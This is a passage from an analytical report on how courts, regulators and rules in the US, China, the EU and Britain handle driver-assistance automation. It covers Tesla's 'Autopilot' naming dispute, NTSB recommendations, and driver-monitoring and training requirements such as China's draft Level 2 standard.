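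In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish names the tendency to blame the driver after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, the human operator takes the blame for a failure in a system they only partly controlled, which protects the technology and its maker. Elish's examples include the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island and the crash of Air France Flight 447.

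The idea fits some drivers better than others. The drivers on Volvo's test track who watched the obstacle and waited for the car to react had been misled by half an hour of faultless automation. McGee had more control, since he didn't have to search for his phone while pressing the accelerator. But even when a court assigns 67% of the fault to a driver, the carmaker may be able to prevent the next crash more cheaply than the driver could, for example by adding a camera.

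Many cases end without a ruling. Carscoops' *Tesla Settles Potentially Costly Lawsuit Over Autopilot Death* (2026) reports a settlement in September. A settlement costs the carmaker money, but other companies do not learn from it what a court would have required of them. Carmakers can also face consequences for harm through defect investigations. In July 2026, NHTSA (2026) upgraded its investigation into whether FSD detects poor visibility and alerts the driver in time.

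### Names and advertising

California tried to change Tesla's incentives through the company's licence to sell cars. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) objected to the terms "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability", and to a description of trips with "no action required by the person in the driver's seat". The DMV filed its case in November 2023 over marketing that dated from May 2021.

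An administrative judge found Tesla's marketing misleading and proposed suspending its manufacturer and dealer licences for 30 days. In December 2025 the California DMV accepted the findings but softened the penalty, giving Tesla 60 days to deal with the name "Autopilot". The DMV's *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026) reports that Tesla stopped using the name in its California marketing and so avoided suspension. Tesla had already renamed its other system "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)".

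Tesla still disputes the finding. In February 2026, it asked a Los Angeles court to cancel the order, which it said "wrongfully and baselessly" labels it a false advertiser (Konnath, 2026, *Tesla Says Calif. DMV 'Baselessly' Called It A False Advertiser*). No outcome seems to have been reported.

The threat led Tesla to change the name within two months of the decision. But Tesla had already used the disputed terms for years, and it lost no days of sales. A company that expects the same treatment could reasonably keep a misleading name until a regulator sets a deadline. Companies can also limit a change to one market. Tesla renamed FSD "Tesla Assisted Driving" in Europe after German objections but kept the old name in the United States (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla drops 'Full Self-Driving' name in Europe after Germany pushback*).

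Private lawsuits over advertising have had less effect so far. In October 2026 the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled that California buyers could not sue Tesla together over its claim that its cars had the hardware for full self-driving, because they could not show that all of them had seen the claim. Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Blocks Class Actions Over Tesla's Self-Driving Claims* (2026) notes that the court did not decide whether the claim was false, and the case continues. But few buyers will hire a lawyer on their own to recover the price of software.

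The same court had rejected an investors' suit in December 2025, partly because Tesla had said its technology needed a "fully attentive driver", according to Bloomberg Government's *Tesla, Elon Musk End Investor Autopilot Accusations on Appeal* (2025). A disclaimer can therefore protect a carmaker in court, even though Singer and Jenness found that people who know they must pay attention can still overestimate what the car can do.

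### Recommendations that nobody has to follow

The NTSB has pressed for better monitoring and crash data since its report on the 2016 Williston crash. The responses show how much carmakers and agencies will do when refusing has few consequences for them.

| Recommendation | Addressed to | Status in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Find a better measure of attention than force on the wheel (2017) | Six carmakers | Open: five responses acceptable, one unacceptable |
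| Define the data needed to investigate crashes with automation (2017) | US Department of Transportation | Closed: unacceptable |
| Make new cars record these data, and make carmakers report crashes and miles driven with automation (2017) | NHTSA | Closed: unacceptable |
| Develop standards for driver monitoring, then require them (2020) | NHTSA | Closed: acceptable |
| Help NHTSA develop those standards (2020) | SAE International | Closed: no response |

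The carmakers' record is better than the worked example would predict, though "open" means that even the five with acceptable responses had not fully satisfied the NTSB. NHTSA's "acceptable" rating is also generous. The agency has researched monitoring and presented early results in November 2025, but it has not produced a standard. It told the NTSB that SAE International had shown little interest in helping and that the agency could develop the standard alone.

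In 2024 NHTSA planned to start work on a rule that could have required cars to record how their automation was operating before a crash, but it dropped the plan in 2025. It did extend the required pre-crash recording from 5 seconds to 20, without requiring any data on automation. The NTSB called the inaction on automation data "alarming".

When recording is voluntary, carmakers have a reason to avoid learning what happens in their cars. Recording more data creates more evidence for regulators and people who sue them, and learning of more crashes means having to report more. Nine carmakers each reported fewer than ten crashes involving Level 2 systems between July 2021 and December 2025. Some may have sold few cars with these systems, but others may not have learned of crashes that happened in theirs. Carmakers also have some reason to record, because a recording can help them, for instance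 by showing that the driver was pressing the accelerator.

In April 2026 the NTSB replaced its earlier requests with new ones. It asked the Department of Transportation for guidelines on designing Level 2 systems to keep drivers engaged and on maximum speeds for those systems. It asked NHTSA to require driver monitoring that adds up short glances away from the road and can distinguish looking at the road from looking at a phone in the same line of sight.

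### Why cameras spread anyway

Ford, General Motors, Subaru, Tesla and others have installed driver-facing cameras in cars sold in the United States, though no federal rule requires them. This suggests that incentives are stronger than the worked example implies. European ratings and rules probably help, because a carmaker that has to design a camera for Europe can fit it in American cars at little extra cost.

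A camera also lets a carmaker sell hands-free driving, because a sensor that measures force on the steering wheel can't check attention when the driver is allowed to let go. This gives the company a good reason to install a camera but a much weaker one to make the alerts strict. The 2024 ratings fit this pattern, since several of the systems that failed the monitoring tests had cameras. Tesla fits it too, since it eased its alerts but kept the camera.

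Owners may also mind monitoring less than carmakers fear. Most Subaru owners who answered the 2024 survey kept their monitoring systems on, though few of those invited replied. If stricter monitoring cost the carmaker in the worked example less than $30 in lost sales instead of $100, it would pay for itself even if the carmaker bore only 20% of the harm. A carmaker could estimate the lost sales by giving stricter alerts to a random group of owners and comparing how often they and other owners buy the same brand again.

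## Rules that require training, monitoring or clear interfaces

A carmaker that tightens its alerts alone may lose customers to rivals, but a rule that applies to every carmaker removes that risk. China has gone furthest by requiring drivers to complete training before they can use Level 2 automation, starting on 1 January 2027 under the mandatory standard GB 47955-2026. The European Union requires distraction warnings in all new cars but no such training. Britain has legislated mainly for self-driving cars, and the United States has no federal standard for driver monitoring.

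### Training before first use in China

According to *组合驾驶辅助系统有了明确安全规范* (徐, 2026), a newspaper report on the final Chinese standard, users must read the instructions and train before using the system, keep their hands on the wheel and their eyes on the road, and respond promptly to alerts. They must also confirm periodically that they have read and understood the instructions.

The detailed clauses described here come from a consultation draft by the industry ministry (工业和信息化部), *智能网联汽车 组合驾驶辅助系统安全要求* (2025), and figures may differ in the final standard. The draft requires the car to check at every start, through biometric recognition or an account login, whether the driver has completed the training. The system must not engage until it has confirmed that the driver has done so.

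Drivers must also confirm at least every 30 days that they have read and understood the instructions. They can confirm only while the car is stationary, and must use at least two separate actions, such as a double tap. The instructions must cover the driver's responsibilities, the system's abilities and limits, the conditions it was designed for, the meaning of each alert, and what to do after a crash. But the chapter on user information sets no minimum length, syllabus or test for the training.

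A double tap is poor evidence that a driver understands the car. Drivers in the month-long Autopilot study learned to silence reminders by nudging the wheel, and many Chinese drivers will presumably learn to double-tap just as quickly. Answering one question about a limit that drivers rarely meet, such as how the car responds to stationary vehicles at high speed, would take only a little longer and would refresh the kind of knowledge that drivers tend to forget.

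The account login can also mistake an untrained driver for a trained one. If a husband drives while his trained wife is logged in, the car will treat him as trained. To prevent this, the draft has the instructions advise owners to log out before handing over the car. Biometric recognition would be more reliable, but carmakers may choose either method.

*《智能网联汽车 组合驾驶辅助系统安全要求》（征求意见稿）编制说明* (全国汽车标准化技术委员会, 2025), the official explanation of the draft, compares this duty with UN Regulation 171, which covers Level 2 systems. The UN rule requires periodic confirmation only for systems that start lane changes themselves, every month or, if the car can tell drivers apart, every three months. China extended the duty to all the Level 2 systems its standard covers, but the explanation cites no study of drivers to support the training or the 30-day interval.

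Carmakers prove that they meet the training requirements by submitting documents. Nobody has to test whether trained drivers know more than untrained ones or supervise the car better. This is a serious omission, because training rarely changed drivers' unprompted decisions in experiments.

### How soon the alerts come

The Chinese draft takes most of its alert timings from UN Regulation 171. The table compares both with UN Regulation 79, an older rule on steering systems. Each time is the maximum allowed after the driver lets go of the wheel or looks away.

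| Event | UN Regulation 79 | UN Regulation 171 | Chinese draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| First hands-on reminder | 15 s | 5 s, or 10 s if the car detects eyes on the road | Same as Regulation 171 |
| Stronger hands-on reminder | 30 s | 15 or 20 s | Same as Regulation 171 |
| First eyes-on reminder | None | 5 s | 5 s |
| Stronger eyes-on reminder | None | 8 s | 8 s |
| Alert to take control at once, if the eyes stay off the road | None | 13 s | 13 s |
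| Hands-free driving | No | On motorways, up to 130 km/h | No |

If the driver still does not respond, the most capable Chinese systems, which follow a navigation route, must begin stopping the car within another 10 seconds. A driver who looks away and never looks back could therefore travel for 23 seconds, or 767 metres at 120 km/h, before the car begins to stop. Simpler systems, which only keep a lane or change lanes at the driver's command, must keep up their strongest alert for at least 10 seconds, but the draft does not require them to stop the car.

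The five-second limit is the same as Ford's in BlueCruise and has the same weakness, which is that it applies to a single look away from the road. The draft also lets an eyes-on reminder end once the driver has looked back for 0.2 seconds. The timings in the Chinese draft and Regulation 171 do not require the car to add up short glances, so the San Antonio driver's short looks at his screen just before the crash would not have triggered an alert under either rule.

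China's ban on hands-free driving would have affected that driver more, because he was not touching the wheel. It is doubtful that the ban would have prevented the crash, since reminders to hold the wheel made no clear difference on Volvo's test track. The drafters say their rule is stricter than the UN's but give no evidence that it is safer.

### Testing the monitor on easy faces

Each monitoring test in the draft uses at least three adults of typical build, with no glasses, hats, masks or noticeable facial hair. They drive on a track and take their hands off the wheel, close their eyes, or do both. If the system works at night, they repeat the tests in the dark.

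These are easy cases, because closed eyes are a much clearer signal than eyes resting on a phone at the top of the steering wheel, which the Ford's camera failed to catch in Philadelphia. A system could also pass all these tests and fail for a bearded driver in glasses, though in its draft China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology does ask carmakers for documents showing that their monitoring copes with differences in people's features and clothing. Euro NCAP's test covers a wider range of drivers and includes the raised phone, so a carmaker that designs for it should have little trouble with the Chinese test.

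Some other conditions go further than current American practice. Level 2 automation must not engage unless the driver is belted in, the driver monitoring is working and emergency braking is on. Ford's BlueCruise, for example, works with emergency braking off. The draft also prevents drivers using navigation systems from setting a standing offset above the speed limit, such as the 20 mph that Ford allows. But it lets the driver choose a cruising speed, and when the limit drops, the car may ask for confirmation before slowing down. A driver could apparently decline and keep going despite the speeding alert.

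### Half an hour without the system

Under the draft, inattention locks the driver out for at least 30 minutes if it leads to any of the following:

- The car once has to start stopping by itself.
- A system that cannot do this keeps up its strongest alert for 10 seconds.
- The driver twice keeps looking away until the car gives the alert to take control at once.
- The car gives three of the stronger reminders within 30 minutes.

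After a lockout, the car must prompt the driver to read the instructions again. This is probably the best-timed lesson in the standard, because the driver has just made a mistake and has a reason to wonder why the system is off. The prompt may also help drivers who do not realise they have been locked out, as happened with some in the Autopilot study.

The limits are lenient towards drivers who respond quickly. Only the stronger alerts count towards a lockout, so a driver who always looks up at the first reminder can keep getting reminders indefinitely. Even if both of the San Antonio driver's alerts had been the stronger kind, he would have been one alert short of a lockout. Because the draft applies these rules within the current ignition cycle, a driver might also be able to clear a lockout by stopping and restarting the car.

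Lockouts could also affect attentive drivers if the car detects hands only by the force on the wheel, as may have happened in the Autopilot study. The draft gives such drivers up to 10 seconds to trigger the sensor before a reminder counts, which should be enough for most people.

The draft requires every car with Level 2 automation to also have lane keeping assistance and emergency braking. These systems make a lockout less dangerous for sleepy drivers, but they don't replace stopping to rest.

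UN Regulation 171 originally required a lockout after prolonged inattention but did not specify how many instances would trigger it. An amended version, already in force, has nearly the same triggers as China's rule and the same 30-minute lockout. China's explanation of its rule cites the amended version as the model, but reports no test of whether a 30-minute lockout deters drivers better than one lasting 10 minutes or the rest of the trip.

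### Controls that let the driver join in

The Chinese draft also regulates how cars tell drivers which mode they are in. Each time a system engages, the car must indicate by light or sound which type of system it is. If the driver switches Level 2 automation off, the car may not automatically fall back to adaptive cruise control or lane centring. With that fallback, the car would still be doing part of the driving after the driver had told it to stop driving, although many drivers would find it convenient.

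Two clauses encourage the driver to intervene. Under the first, the system may resume speed control without another command if the driver brakes and the car loses no more than 30 km/h within two seconds. 全国汽车标准化技术委员会, the national committee for automotive standards, explains that drivers may delay braking if every touch of the pedal switches the system off. Mueller gave the same explanation for drivers' reluctance to steer. It remains a hypothesis, but acting on it here seems to carry little risk if it is wrong.

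The second clause covers steering during lane changes and similar manoeuvres. The driver can make a small correction without cancelling the manoeuvre, and the carmaker decides what counts as small. The committee gives 5 newton metres or 5 degrees as examples. The driver must always be able to override the steering with a force of no more than 50 newtons.

These clauses allow cooperative control but do not require it, so a carmaker may still sell a system that switches off whenever the driver brakes or steers.

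### Who wrote the standard, and who objected

Companies that the standard regulates helped write it. Internet Info Agency's *Draft Mandatory National Standard for Level 2 ADAS Released* (2026) lists BYD, Xiaomi, Tesla's Shanghai subsidiary, BMW, Mercedes-Benz, Volkswagen and a Huawei affiliate among the drafters. Their involvement may explain why the timings match what many cars can already do.

In mid-2025 the committee asked 137 members of its driver-assistance working group for comments, and 64 of them sent 1,764. Two months later, it wrote "none" under the heading for major disagreements. The explanation does not list the comments, so outsiders cannot tell what the companies objected to or how much the drafters conceded.

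The committee estimated that companies would need three months to a year to change software and about two years to change hardware, so it proposed a staggered start. Newly approved models have to comply from January 2027 and already approved models from January 2028, with an extra year in each case for data-recording equipment. A Chinese buyer could therefore still get a new car without the training check during 2027.

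The delay would also let researchers measure the effect by comparing insurance claims for the same model before and after it complied, using models with a different start date to account for changes in traffic and weather. The committee describes no such plan. In its validation work, which involved four test laboratories and vehicles from six carmakers, it checked that inspectors could carry out the tests but did not study how owners behaved.

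Enforcement is simpler. Carmakers submit documents, and laboratories run each track test once and then drive the car on public roads for at least 72 hours. A system that works both on motorways and on other roads must complete 72 hours on each. If a model fails, the industry ministry can keep it off the list of vehicles that companies may produce.

### Names, courts and Level 3 in China

Chinese rules on marketing came before the training duty. A 2025 government guide, gov.cn's *智能网联汽车产品准入、召回及软件在线升级管理与技术指南*, forbids carmakers to name or advertise a Level 2 system in a way that implies it can drive itself. It also requires them to set up ways of informing users and to monitor and analyse safety incidents. The "AutonoDrive" experiment supports the marketing rule better than any study supports the 30-day confirmation.

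*Chinese Automated Driving Standards* (2026), an unofficial guide, describes two later steps that give carmakers a reason to comply. In August 2026, four agencies began a year of inspections that cover, among other things, whether marketing matches what cars can do and whether carmakers have assessed foreseeable misuse. In September, the Supreme People's Court issued guidance for crashes involving driver assistance. Courts can consider a defect in the car alongside the driver's fault, give buyers a remedy for misleading claims about automation, and order companies to hand over complete driving records. Without those records, outsiders may be unable to establish whether the system was on, as the BlueCruise investigations showed.

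A separate mandatory standard for Levels 3 and 4, GB 44721-2026, takes effect on 1 July 2027. According to TechNode, it covers the interface between car and driver, notices to users, and remote assistance. China is also revising its road traffic law. The August 2026 draft has nine articles on automated vehicles. One would require carmakers to show that these vehicles obey traffic rules before selling them.

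### Distraction warnings in every new European car

Since July 2026, the European Union's General Safety Regulation of 2019 has required all new cars, with or without driving automation, to warn distracted drivers. The detailed rules, from 2023, require an alert when the driver looks down for more than 6 seconds at speeds between 20 and 50 km/h, or more than 3.5 seconds at higher speeds.

The higher-speed limit is stricter than the 5 seconds in Regulation 171 and close to the 3.4 seconds that Volvo's researchers used for their first reminder. That reminder did not stop many of their drivers from crashing. The higher-speed limit also has the same weakness as the Chinese limit, because both apply to a single look.

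To protect drivers' privacy, the regulation also requires the car to delete the monitoring data immediately after processing and not make it available to anyone else. This addresses one of the main objections to cameras, but it makes the rule's effect harder to study, because researchers cannot collect the alerts from ordinary cars. They could still compare a model's crash rates before and after it gained the warning.

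UN Regulation 171 requires manufacturers of approved Level 2 systems to monitor the systems' safety in use and report to the approval authority. The results could eventually show whether serious incidents are more frequent with hands-free systems than with hands-on ones, if the reports include the distance driven with each.

The EU driving licence directive adopted in October 2025 also requires learner drivers to know about driver assistance systems. Member states have three years to put it into national law and another year to prepare, so most learners will not notice a change before 2029. The requirement does not apply to people who already have a licence, including most buyers of new cars.

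### When a Level 3 car gets no answer

UN Regulation 157 covers Level 3 systems that keep a car in its lane. If the driver does not respond to a takeover request, which the regulation calls a "transition demand", the car must make the request more insistent within 4 seconds. The car must normally wait at least 10 seconds from the start of the request before it begins a "minimum risk manoeuvre", which usually means slowing to a stop with the hazard lights on. It can begin sooner if there is a severe fault.

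The 10-second threshold has the best experimental support of any in these rules, as drivers in the experiments seldom seemed to need longer to take over. The manoeuvre is for drivers who never respond.

The regulation also requires the car to keep checking that the driver is available, which allows a driver to read e-mail but not to fall asleep. The car must detect at least two signs, such as blinking, head movement or use of the controls, within the last 30 seconds. If it doesn't, it warns the driver, and if nothing changes within 15 seconds, it issues a transition demand, which is a request to take over driving.

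Carmakers must demonstrate all this to an approval authority before selling the car. Few Level 3 cars are on sale, so it will probably be some time before anyone knows how well the rule works with ordinary owners. A newer UN rule, Regulation 185, covers automated driving more broadly. In November 2026 China, the EU, Japan, Britain, the United States and others proposed a programme of amendments to it, with final drafts due by January 2029.

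### Britain's user-in-charge

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 changes who is legally responsible for how a car drives. If the government has authorised a car to drive itself and the system is on, the person in the driver's seat becomes the "user-in-charge". Prosecutors cannot charge that person with offences arising from how the car drives, such as speeding. This protection ends once the car has told the person to take over (a "transition demand") and the time allowed for doing so has run out. The person must therefore stay fit to drive, and the car must be able to deal safely with someone who does not respond.

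This gives the user a clear reason to learn what a transition demand looks and sounds like. The Act leaves the length of the demand and other details to later regulations and authorisations, so the evidence behind the Act's rules will depend on them. The government has aimed to bring the whole scheme into force in the second half of 2027.

A Level 2 car does not count as self-driving under the Act because somebody has to watch the road, so the Act does not require training or monitoring for Level 2 drivers. Its marketing rules do protect them, however. It is an offence to promote a car in a way likely to make people think it can drive itself safely without supervision, unless the government has authorised it to do so. A company could be prosecuted for this, whereas California let Tesla avoid suspension by changing a name.

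The Act also requires the government to monitor how authorised vehicles perform and to publish a report every year. This requirement is firmer than the Chinese drafters' commitment to measurement, but it does not cover Level 2.

### American research without a rule

The 2021 infrastructure law required the US Department of Transportation to study, within three years, whether driver monitoring could reduce distraction, complacency and misuse of driver assistance. The department had to begin writing a rule if the research justified one, but NHTSA has not produced a standard. Even with a standard, carmakers would certify their own compliance, and NHTSA would check afterwards.

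Since 2023, California has instead required dealers and manufacturers to give buyers of cars with partial automation a notice describing what the system does and its limits, both at delivery and after software updates that add or change such features. Dealers and manufacturers also may not use a name or advertisement that would lead a reasonable person to believe that the car is autonomous.

The notice costs very little. The Southampton experiment suggests that it could correct some mistaken beliefs, such as those about glare, but would help less with hazards that drivers have to notice for themselves. California requires the seller to provide the notice, but the buyer does not have to read it.
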